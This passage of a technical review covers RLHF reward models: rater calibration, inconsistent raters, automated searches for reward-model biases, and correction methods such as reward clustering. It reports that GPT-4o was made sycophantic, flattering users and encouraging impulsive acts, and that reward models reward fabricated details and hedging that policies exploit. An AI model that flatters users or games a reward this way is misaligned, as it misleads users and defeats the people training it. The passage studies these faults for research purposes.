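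Calibration has limits. With 20 items, a rater who guesses has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right, so a short test will make some guessers look sensitive. Sensitivity to planted errors also may not carry over to other errors, since a rater who catches wrong dates won't necessarily catch a faulty argument.

### Borrowing strength from other raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, deals with the shortage of data per rater by pulling each rater's estimate towards the average. This is a classical statistical method called shrinkage. PEBS starts with an ordinary reward model and uses its scores to predict each rater's numerical ratings:

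rating = slope × score + offset

It first fits a separate line for each rater, then sets

final slope = ω × rater's own slope + (1 − ω) × average slope

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of true slopes between raters and V is the uncertainty in this rater's own slope, which falls as ratings accumulate. If V equals τ² after five ratings, for example, the rater's own slope gets half the weight at that point and 80% after 20. The offset gets the same treatment.

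Raj tested this on 1,394 raters in PRISM, who rated responses from 0 to 100:

| Method | Typical prediction error, in points |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% compared with one line for everybody. When Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the reduction was still 7.55%. Shrinkage began to help once a rater had given five ratings, whereas unshrunk lines needed 20 to do as well as the single line. Predictions improved for 71.9% of raters and got worse for the rest. Shrinkage can make predictions worse for raters who really are unusual, because it pulls their lines towards everyone else's.

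The results are weaker evidence about sensitivity than the headline figure suggests. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and adding the slopes contributed about one further percentage point. An offset is a rater's general tendency to rate high or low, and it cancels when that rater compares two responses. The slope is also an imperfect measure of sensitivity, because a rater who scores every response between 40 and 60 has a shallow slope but may rank them all perfectly.

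PEBS also leaves the reward model's ranking unchanged, because a rising line keeps scores in the same order. The reward model's accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with one line for all raters and with shrinkage. On MultiPref, whose raters gave graded preferences between responses, the error fell by only 0.47%, though Raj's formula had predicted a drop of about 18%.

Results also depended on the underlying language model in a related test that grouped ratings by prompt instead of by rater. When the reward model in that test was trained to predict coherence, the error fell by 42% for Phi-3-medium and rose by 171% for Llama-3-8B.

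In one reinforcement learning experiment that Raj reports, the reward collapsed with uncorrected scores once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but did not collapse with corrected scores. The correction also rescales the scores, which has the same effect as changing the KL weight λ, so the rescaling may explain some of the difference.

### Raters without a settled preference

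Per-rater methods assume that each rater has a stable preference to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues checked this in the PRISM dataset by finding 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of those cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Of the 44 cases with such a gap where the prompt and response were identical, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 16.7% of ratings on equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in technical phrasing.

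Raters who guess at everything distort the balance between strong and weak preferences. Here is what a calibrated reward model learns if 40% of raters guess and the rest share the preference in the first column:

| Rate among raters with a preference | Log-odds | Rate in the whole pool | Learned credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |

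The faintest preference keeps 60% of its credit and the strongest keeps only 41%, so the strongest is worth only ten times as much as the faintest in the reward model, compared with about 15 times among raters with settled preferences. If the developer then lowers λ to restore the effect of the strongest preference, the policy will overuse the faint feature relative to what those raters want. This isn't overshoot as defined against the labels, because the reward model has learned them correctly. The distortion reverses when only indifferent raters guess, since their guesses fall mainly on nearly tied pairs.

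Removing guessers would correct the balance, but inconsistent raters may also differ in their opinions. In PluriHarms, raters with above-median inconsistency rated harm 13.2 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive. But the gap could also arise because random answers average out near the middle of the scale, which lowers the average if most of the content is harmful, or because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that filtering on consistency produces a better reward model.

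Consistency tests also miss influences that affect many raters at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that prolonged stressful work could shift raters' preferences in the same direction, and they describe how to test this. Pooling labels would not cancel such a shift, and raters under the same strain might still agree with one another.

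### OpenAI's 2025 rollback

An episode at OpenAI shows how favourable averages can outweigh a few people's unease. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of the company's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

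OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' subjective reports alone. It released the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Within days it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

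None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release didn't test for sycophancy either, so OpenAI had no measurement to back up the testers' vague reports.

Training had also used aggregate signals. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

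The case resembles the pool in which a tenth of raters see an error and the rest favour the flawed response, but the testers may not have been more sensitive than ordinary users. They had spent significant time with the model before release, and a pattern of flattery is easier to recognise over many conversations than in one reply. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from one correct warning how much weight such warnings deserve. OpenAI nevertheless committed to blocking future releases on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good.

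### Choosing sensitive raters

Developers could collect more labels from raters who notice more. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the rater together, so that each label adds as much information as possible. Because information grows with the square of a rater's sensitivity, β, these methods can give a few people most of the influence. If 10% of raters are six times as sensitive as the rest, they supply about 80% of the information on nearly even comparisons.

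That is an advantage if raters agree on what makes a response good and differ only in how well they perceive it. But experts may also have different tastes. If they notice technical vocabulary more readily and like it more, a reward model that relies on them will reward it even though most users prefer plain words.

Selecting raters for agreement with one another can have the opposite fault. In the pool with the factual error, raters who catch the error agree with a randomly chosen member of the majority 45.5% of the time, while two members of the majority agree with each other 50.5% of the time. A developer who removed raters for disagreeing too often would tend to remove those who caught the error.

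Demographic balance only partly protects against a loss of representativeness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research showing that language datasets already align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people, so selecting raters could worsen that imbalance. But in the two studies that checked, demographics predicted little about individual raters. Of the six characteristics Raj examined, only gender was reliably related to how people used the rating scale, and it explained under 2% of the variation in their offsets. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of raters' inconsistency. So a developer could remove the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, keep much the same demographic mix, and still end up with harsher judgements of harm.

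The case for selecting raters is strongest when responses have a checkable answer. A rater who overlooks a wrong date has made a mistake rather than expressed a preference, so little is lost by relying on someone who catches it. For tone or vocabulary, the aim is usually to satisfy the people who will read the responses, and being quick to notice technical words doesn't make a rater's taste more representative of theirs. Liu and colleagues see the central statistical problem here as choosing whether to target everyone's average preferences, a subgroup's or an individual's.

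Developers could ask sensitive raters to point out differences and a representative group to judge whether those differences matter. The second group would be more likely to notice errors, but also features they might never have noticed while reading normally. Raters' dislike of conspicuous jargon suggests that they might then reject a word they would otherwise have overlooked.

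## Finding unnamed biases and checking whether raters perceive them

A matched pair can only test a feature that somebody has thought of. OpenAI audited its reward signals for goblins because a researcher had already seen a few in ChatGPT's answers. People are least likely to suspect features that raters barely perceive. Christian and colleagues scored every word in the vocabulary as a one-word answer, but nobody could score every possible paragraph. Researchers therefore look for candidate features by asking a language model to guess what a reward model favours, relating the reward model's scores to a long list of labelled features, or examining the numbers inside the reward model.

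### An automated search

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search for unnamed biases. It counts a feature as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average but makes a judge less likely to choose the response. The judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because human judgements are expensive. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time.

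They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, and had language models generate prompts for each. For each topic, the search went as follows:

1. Six open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored their answers.
2. Another language model saw several answers to the same prompt with their scores and suggested features that distinguished the high-scoring ones. The researchers had reversed the scores, so that it would look for faults. They also didn't mention reward models, so that it wouldn't simply list biases it had read about.
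3. A language model grouped similar suggestions, leaving about 64 candidates.
4. GPT-5-mini rewrote answers to add each feature with as few other changes as possible. The reward model and the judge then compared the versions.
5. The search dropped the weaker candidates, and a language model proposed four variations on each survivor, which went back to step 4.

After five rounds of testing, about 10 candidates remained per topic. One of them, from questions about politicians, had this ancestry:

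| Round | Feature | Average change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This line of investigation began with a typo in a single sampled answer. The reward model penalised the first two features but rewarded a variation on them, triple spaces. No sampled answer contained triple spaces, so nobody could have found this bias by reading high-scoring answers.

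Wang and colleagues then tested the remaining features on new prompts, with rewriters from three companies, and manually removed duplicates and features that people would not mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They included ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!", quoting an official without a source, and using terms from cognitive psychology to answer questions about the model's own consciousness. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge.

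Seven of the 17 candidates (41%) did not hold up. The last test required a significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters, which a real but small bias could easily fail, so 41% is not quite a false-positive rate. Passing also doesn't show that people would agree with the judge. For example, one candidate was advice to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, which some raters might welcome.

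Wang and colleagues wrote a broader version of the quotation candidate by hand, in which the answer gives false but plausible details about an event that never happened. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the fabricated version only 15.6% of the time. If the scores were calibrated log-odds, a gap of 2.52 would mean that raters choose the fabrication about 93% of the time.

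The number of biases the search misses is harder to estimate. To test this, the researchers added an artificial bonus for one of three features, such as opening with "Sure" or "Certainly", and checked whether step 2 produced that feature as a candidate. It often did, even when random noise was much larger than the bonus, and it was most successful when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the feature. Each success rate comes from only ten trials. Thirteen topics produced no candidates at all, which could mean that the reward model has no strong biases there or that the search failed to find them.

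Because the search edits responses and rescores them, it provides evidence about what causes scores to change, but with two gaps. RATE rewrites each answer twice, but most of the features here were rare in the original answers, so the researchers saved money by comparing a single rewrite with the original. The measured effect of a feature therefore includes the effect of anything else the rewriting changed. The rewriters were also told to keep the length about the same, but in one printed example a refusal grows from 5 words to 29. Using three rewriters guards against the habits of one, but not against changes that all three make.

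In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a newer method that tests each explanation in two ways. A language model suggests which feature led a reward model to score one response above another. The researchers then add that feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, up to a quarter of suggestions would pass both tests. GPT-4o's suggestions passed both 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model, and those from smaller models trained on the results of such tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. A plausible explanation of a reward model's preference is therefore more likely to fail these tests than to pass them, even when it comes from a model trained for the task.

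Researchers extracted six possible biases, including polished wording and an assertive tone, from 50 pairs scored by one reward model. Some of their examples involve very small changes, such as replacing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" with "You should expect around 70% accuracy". A rater could see the changed word by comparing the sentences closely, but might well miss it in a long answer.

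### Regressing scores on labelled features

Rewriting is slow, and it changes responses in unintended ways. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, instead analysed responses as they were. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in Anthropic's preference dataset for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

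score = constant for the pair + total of (coefficient × feature label) + error

and called each coefficient a "feature imprint". Each pair has its own constant, so subtracting one response's equation from the other's leaves

score gap = total of (coefficient × difference in label) + error

The coefficient for eloquence comes from pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo labelled only one response eloquent. It estimates how much higher that response scores when the other labelled features are the same.

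They compared two versions of an OpenAssistant reward model, one trained with Anthropic's comparisons and one without. Adding the comparisons raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the coefficient for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The scores covered about the same range in both versions, so the drop for eloquence is not just a change of scale. In this case, training on human choices reduced the reward for a stylistic feature that already raised the model's scores.

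A coefficient of 0.81 would still predict that raters choose the eloquent response 69% of the time, other things being equal. To find out whether that is too high, one could fit a logistic regression of the raters' choices on the same label differences and compare the coefficients, since both would be in log-odds. Revel and colleagues instead looked for features that predict when the reward model disagrees with raters, and found that disagreement was more likely when the response raters rejected was eloquent. But any positive weight on eloquence, including the correct one, would have this effect, so the finding isn't evidence that the reward model overweights eloquence.

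Regression can't establish cause, because the coefficient for eloquence also includes the effect of any unlabelled quality, such as accuracy, that tends to accompany eloquence. Comparing a regression on the reward model's scores with one on the raters' choices would help only if the reward model detects accuracy as reliably as the raters do.

The labels can also be unreliable. When Revel and colleagues had two other language models label a sample of the responses, the labels for eloquence and sentiment sometimes had no correlation with GPT-4 Turbo's. Random labelling errors shrink a feature's estimated coefficient. If half of all responses have a feature and the labels are right 75% of the time, the estimate is half the true value. The shrinkage is greatest for faint features, because labellers are more likely to miss them.

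Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement were about 1.1 times as high where the chosen response had become less positive, and likewise where the rejected one had become more positive. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect. This is a reason to doubt that the eloquence coefficient of 0.81 is causal, though the poor labels could also explain the lack of effect.

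### Looking inside the reward model

Both approaches rely on a language model to notice a feature in the text. A sparse autoencoder does not. This is a small neural network that takes the list of numbers by which a model represents a text, h, and approximates it as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + z₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed pattern, and each z measures how strongly that pattern is present. For any one text, nearly all the z's are zero. As *IR³* (2026) points out, a reward model's last layer simply takes a weighted sum of h, so splitting h into patterns splits the score too:

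score ≈ constant + z₁(w·v₁) + z₂(w·v₂) + z₃(w·v₃) + …

Here w is the list of weights in the last layer. If a pattern contributes w·v = 0.1 per unit of z, and its z is 5 in one response and 3 in the other, it accounts for 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 0.2 points of the score gap. An analyst can calculate this even if nobody suspected the feature.

Setting a z to zero and recomputing the score tests causally whether the reward model's output depends on that internal pattern, but it doesn't show what the pattern corresponds to in the text. Researchers usually name a pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, and the name may be wrong. A pattern labelled "technical vocabulary" might respond to long words, or to the subject of medicine. To check the label, researchers have to add technical words to the text and see whether z rises. The approximation is also incomplete, and a faint bias could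 be in the part it omits.

Searching for patterns that separate good texts from bad ones may also find patterns unrelated to quality, because the two groups usually differ in several ways. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses this kind of search. It trains an autoencoder on every layer of a reward model and selects the patterns whose strength differs most between normal reasoning and reasoning that exploits the reward. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), which analyses a language model, the 1,000 high-reward texts were longer than the 1,000 low-reward ones, so a pattern that separates them might only track length.

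Newer work tries to tie patterns more firmly to meanings or scores. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so each score can be traced to a small number of patterns. *SAFER* (2025) tests the patterns it labels as safety-related by using them to corrupt or clean preference data. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) reserve one z for each of several named features. They train the z for length to follow natural differences in word count, and use lengthened and shortened rewrites to fix which direction means "longer". A separate term absorbs changes that all rewrites share, which addresses much the same problem as RATE's second rewrite. Because somebody has to name the features first, this method gives reliable meanings to known features but doesn't discover new ones.

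Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders before settling on their search. They had less success with them but think the approach deserves further study. Sparse autoencoders have one clear advantage over a language model's suggestions for finding features that raters barely perceive, because a pattern can appear in the autoencoder's dictionary even if no reader would remark on it.

### Adding human raters

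None of these studies measured whether people can perceive the features. Wang and colleagues' search tends to exclude imperceptible ones, since it keeps a feature only if the judge prefers responses without it. If the judge overlooks a feature, responses with it win about half their comparisons, and the search discards the feature even if the reward model strongly rewards it. Triple spaces passed because they are easy to notice. A search for faint features would keep candidates that raise the reward model's score while the judge's preference stays near 50%.

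A fuller check would run three tests on the same pairs. The design below combines the perceptual tests and calibration checks described earlier and does not come from a published study.

In the first test, raters say whether two responses differ in a named feature, such as the number of technical terms. Half the pairs differ in the feature, and the other half differ only in wording. Comparing how often raters say "yes" to each kind gives their sensitivity, d′. In the second test, other raters from the same pool choose the better response in the pairs that differ in the feature. They have to be different people because anyone just asked about technical terms will start to notice them. In the third test, the reward model scores those same pairs. The experimenter rescales its scores to fit raters' choices on ordinary comparisons, then converts the score gap in each pair into a predicted choice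 rate and averages the predictions.

The table gives invented results for four features. A feature counts as detected if d′ is at least 1. For simplicity, choice rates are the same in every pair.

| Outcome | "Yes" when the feature differs / does not | d′ | Raters choose it | Reward model predicts | Excess credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected and liked | 90% / 10% | 2.56 | 65% | 65% | 0 |
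| Undetected but chosen above chance | 22% / 20% | 0.07 | 52% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Undetected and neutral but rewarded | 20% / 20% | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Detected and disliked but rewarded | 85% / 15% | 2.07 | 30% | 55% | 1.05 |

Suppose that the second row describes one extra technical term. Raters judge 1,000 pairs with the extra term and 1,000 without, and report a difference in 220 and 200 of them. Then

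d′ = z(0.22) − z(0.20) = −0.77 + 0.84 = 0.07

which is far below 1, even allowing for chance. In the preference test, 2,548 of 4,900 choices go to the version with the extra term. That is 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%. The log-odds of 52% are 0.08, while the reward model's prediction of 60% corresponds to a credit of 0.41, about five times as much. Even the top of the interval supports a credit of only 0.14.

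The first row could describe numbered steps in a set of instructions, where the reward model has learned a preference that raters hold and could explain. In the third row, the raters' choices don't support the credit the reward model gives the feature, so that credit probably came from the underlying language model or from something that accompanied the feature in the training data. The fourth row is the kind of bias that Wang and colleagues looked for, in which the reward model gets the direction of the preference wrong.

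Only the first test distinguishes the second row from a weak preference for a feature raters see clearly. The excess credit would be the same in both cases, but people can't usefully say whether they want a feature they don't notice.

Existing experiments cover parts of this table. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the second and third tests but not the first, and Juzek and Ward ran only the second. Scoring Juzek and Ward's 30 pairs with a few public reward models would take little work, though 30 pairs would give only a rough estimate of the credit.

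The first test needs a name for the feature, and a pattern found by a sparse autoencoder may not have one. Raters could instead learn the feature from examples. They would sort responses into two piles, with feedback after each, and then sort new ones without feedback. If they can't do better than chance after a few hundred examples, the feature is probably imperceptible to them in practice. If they can, the pattern may turn out to have a simple description.

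### How many judgements it takes

The preference test is by far the most expensive part. Detecting a 52% preference takes about 4,900 independent choices. Testing 17 candidates at once requires a stricter significance level for each, which raises the number to about 9,100 per feature, or 155,000 in all. Real choices aren't independent, and if each rater makes 20 choices with a correlation of just 0.05 between them, the requirement nearly doubles.

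An even split in 4,900 choices is compatible with any true rate from 48.6% to 51.4%, so raters may still have a slight preference. But their choices support a credit of at most about 0.06, so 0.41 is excessive.

It takes much less data to show that a reward model overweights a feature than to show that raters faintly prefer it. If the model predicts that raters will choose the feature 60% of the time and they are indifferent, about 190 choices will usually reveal the gap. If they choose it 52% of the time, it takes about 300. An experimenter could therefore start with the reward model, which takes very little compute to run, and measure how much credit it gives each candidate feature on fresh pairs. Testing all 17 candidates with raters, at 300 choices each, would take 5,100 choices before any correction for testing several at once. The experimenter would then collect thousands more only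 for features where it matters whether raters have a slight preference or none.

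## Methods of correction and their side effects

When tests show that a reward model gives a feature too much credit, a correction should lower the credit to the level that raters' choices support. For the extra technical term in the invented results above, that would mean lowering it from 0.41 to 0.08. Published methods rarely aim for that level. Most push the credit towards zero or below, which suits features that raters dislike or don't care about.

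### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial comparisons to the training data. They found pairs in the Skywork data in which neither response had the target feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. They then paired each rewritten response with the original chosen response and labelled the chosen one as better. They trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

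On average, the reward models' disagreement with the majority of raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The gap between how often the models and the raters favoured the featured version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, hardly changed. The average hides large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with raters |
|---|---|
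| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| List formatting | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

A model that always followed raters' general preference on each feature would still disagree with the majority in 25% to 28% of pairs, so the method removed about half of the avoidable disagreement.

Disagreement between the reward models and human raters rose for lists and flattery, the two features the models had not overvalued. Before the correction, the models favoured lists about as often as raters did, and flattery slightly less often. Adding training pairs in which the response with a list or flattery lost pushed the models away from the raters, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call overcorrection. A developer could avoid this by testing each feature first and adding pairs only for features the model favours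 more often than raters do.

Even then, the final credit depends on how many pairs the developer adds. Suppose that 1,000 training pairs compare a technical response with an otherwise equal plain one, and the technical response wins 55% of them, for a credit of 0.20. Adding 100 pairs in which the technical response always loses lowers its win rate to 50% and its credit to zero. Adding 500 lowers the rate to 37% and the credit to −0.55. The real effect is weaker, because the rewritten response in each added pair was already the worse one, and the difference in quality can explain some of its losses. If that difference is worth 1.39, it takes 250 added pairs to bring the credit to zero. In either case, a developer who knew what credit the raters' choices support could choose the number of pairs to match it.

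GPT-4o also wrote the pairs used for testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to the way GPT-4o adds jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy on the corrected models, and they accept that RewardBench is only a coarse guide to how useful the models would be in training.

### Giving suspect pairs less weight

The DynaCF method of Liu, Miao and colleagues keeps the original training pairs but changes how much each one counts. Before training, simple rules produce a few altered versions of each chosen response, for example by stripping out bullets and bold text, cutting repetition or replacing flattering phrases. In mathematics and code, an altered version must keep every number. During training, the current reward model scores these versions, and the method computes

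sensitivity = average change in the score gap + penalty × share of versions that reverse the preference

weight = the larger of 0.1 and (1 − sensitivity)

If removing a list cuts the chosen response's lead from 1.5 to 1.2, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the pair counts for 70% of its normal weight. The first 5% of training uses ordinary weights, because early scores are a poor guide to what the model will come to rely on.

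On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger. Accuracy on the easy pairs changed by no more than 0.2 points. If score gaps follow a normal distribution, as in the earlier estimate, style's contribution in the smaller model fell from about 0.8 to 0.7 standard deviations, and content's rose from 0.6 to 0.7. Scoring the altered versions increased the computation needed for training by 12% to 13%.

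The weighting rule takes no account of whether the credit was too large. Take pairs that differ only in list formatting, where the list wins 65.5% of the time and deserves a credit of 0.64. The rules alter only chosen responses, so pairs in which the list won lose weight and pairs in which it lost do not. Ignoring the penalty for reversals, the credit c settles where

c = 0.64 + log(1 − c)

which gives 0.29. A correct credit of 0.20 settles at 0.10. The method therefore roughly halves the credit for any minor surface feature that its rules can remove. Whether this brings the model closer to its raters is unknown, since Liu, Miao and colleagues used no new human judgements and trained no policy.

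They also tried using the altered versions as extra training pairs, labelled as still better than the rejected response. The overall RM-Bench score fell from 73.1% to 72.6%, or to 71.8% when the extra pairs had more weight. These differences are small, and unlike the pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, these pairs train the reward model to treat a good response as still good without its formatting. But the result suggests that artificial pairs can reduce accuracy somewhat.

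### Treating close scores as ties

Reward clustering, the method of Viswanathan and colleagues, leaves the reward model alone and changes its scores before they reach the policy. For each group of responses to a prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. It scores each response four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the values inside the reward model. The standard deviation σ of those scores estimates how uncertain the model is.
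2. For each two responses, with scores g apart, it calculates the probability that the true gap is smaller than a margin Δ, treating the errors as normal:

   P = Φ((Δ − g) / v) − Φ((−Δ − g) / v), where v = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

3. It merges responses into clusters, on the condition that P exceeds a cut-off p* for every two members of a cluster.
4. It ranks the clusters by average score and gives each response its cluster's rank as a reward.

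For the Skywork models, Δ was 10 and p* was 0.8. Suppose three responses score 14, 8.2 and 2, each with a σ of 3. P is 0.84 for the first two, 0.81 for the last two, and 0.32 for the first and third. Because 0.32 is below p*, the three can't all share a cluster, which is the same difficulty that Luce's coffee drinker presents. The algorithm merges the closest two, and the rewards become 2, 2 and 1. The middle response now gets the same reward as the top one and a full point more than the bottom one, although its score was almost as close to the bottom one's.

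Clustering can prevent GRPO from enlarging small bonuses. If eight responses fall into one cluster, they all get the same reward, so a bonus of 0.02 for a technical word has no effect. The bonus still has an effect if it moves a response into another cluster.

On the "Ties" prompts of RewardBench 2, clustering made equally good answers tie more often (higher specificity) but separated good answers from bad ones less often (lower discriminative ability):

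| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | Prompts with every correct answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

The average of specificity and discriminative ability rose for all four models. The last column, which is part of the benchmark's own measure, looks much worse because a prompt fails if even one wrong answer falls in the same cluster as a right one. Which measure is fairer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, it trains the policy towards a mannerism. When it scores a right answer and a wrong one the same, the policy gets no extra reward for the right one.

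Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. Taking more dropout samples didn't improve the results, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the fixed margin. A margin of 10 is very wide. If the scores were calibrated log-odds, it would treat odds of 22,000 to one as no difference. Skywork's scores are far from calibrated, but a margin this wide also ignores most real differences that many raters can faintly detect when their judgments are combined.

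### Training with clustered rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested how clustering affects a policy using the reward models that had learned to reward hedging words. When a fifth of the training pairs favoured hedging, the policy trained on unmodified scores got better at following instructions for a while, then got worse as its answers filled up with "possibly". The policy trained on clustered scores hedged a little at first, but by step 64 it answered the riddle without hedging, beginning "I am a Casino", and it gave the same answer at step 112. When only a tenth of the pairs favoured hedging, training on unmodified scores still reduced accuracy, although the hedging was less conspicuous. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores, a simpler remedy, did well in this case but disastrously when a fifth of the pairs favoured hedging.

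The second experiment used the four public reward models, two KL weights and three tests, two of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and one of following instructions, which makes 24 comparisons. Each policy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each setting had three runs with different random seeds. Clustering was better in 10 comparisons and indistinguishable in the other 14, so Viswanathan and colleagues report no regressions. The results on MATH, where the starting model scored 47.2%, show what "indistinguishable" can mean. They give the average and standard deviation of each set of three runs:

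| Reward model | λ | Unmodified scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

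For Skywork V2 at λ = 0.05, clustering lowered the average by 18 points, but this doesn't count as a regression because the standard deviation is 28.3. Those figures fit two runs at about 50% and one near zero. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that in the failed run the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, and that policies trained on unmodified scores sometimes did the same. That explanation seems fair, but three runs are too few to tell whether clustering makes such failures more or less common.

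The 10 improvements are more than chance would produce, and the gains were large with ArmoRM and, at the lower KL weight, with GRM. But the 24 comparisons are not independent. Each policy was scored on all three tests, so there are only eight separate settings. They also all use the same base model and training algorithm. Clustering made training take about 15% longer.

### Does a policy need the variance?

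Clustering reduces the variation in rewards, and there is an argument that policies need this variation to learn. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy currently writes to a prompt. They prove that the time training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

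(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold, because when all the likely responses score about the same, small changes to the policy hardly change its average score, and the gradient used for training is almost zero. The scores can be this close even if the reward model ranks every response correctly, since accuracy depends on the order of the scores and not on the distance between them.

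In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models to imitate it and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true scores while keeping their order. With all scores on the same overall scale, the five imitations had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. The sixth ranked all of them correctly but had a variance of 0.11, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the imitations raised the true reward faster than training with the true reward did.

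With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imitations and could start to fall. Razin and colleagues also found that variance and accuracy combined predicted early progress better than variance alone (a correlation of 0.94 versus 0.83). They argue that a reward model needs enough variance, but that more does not always help.

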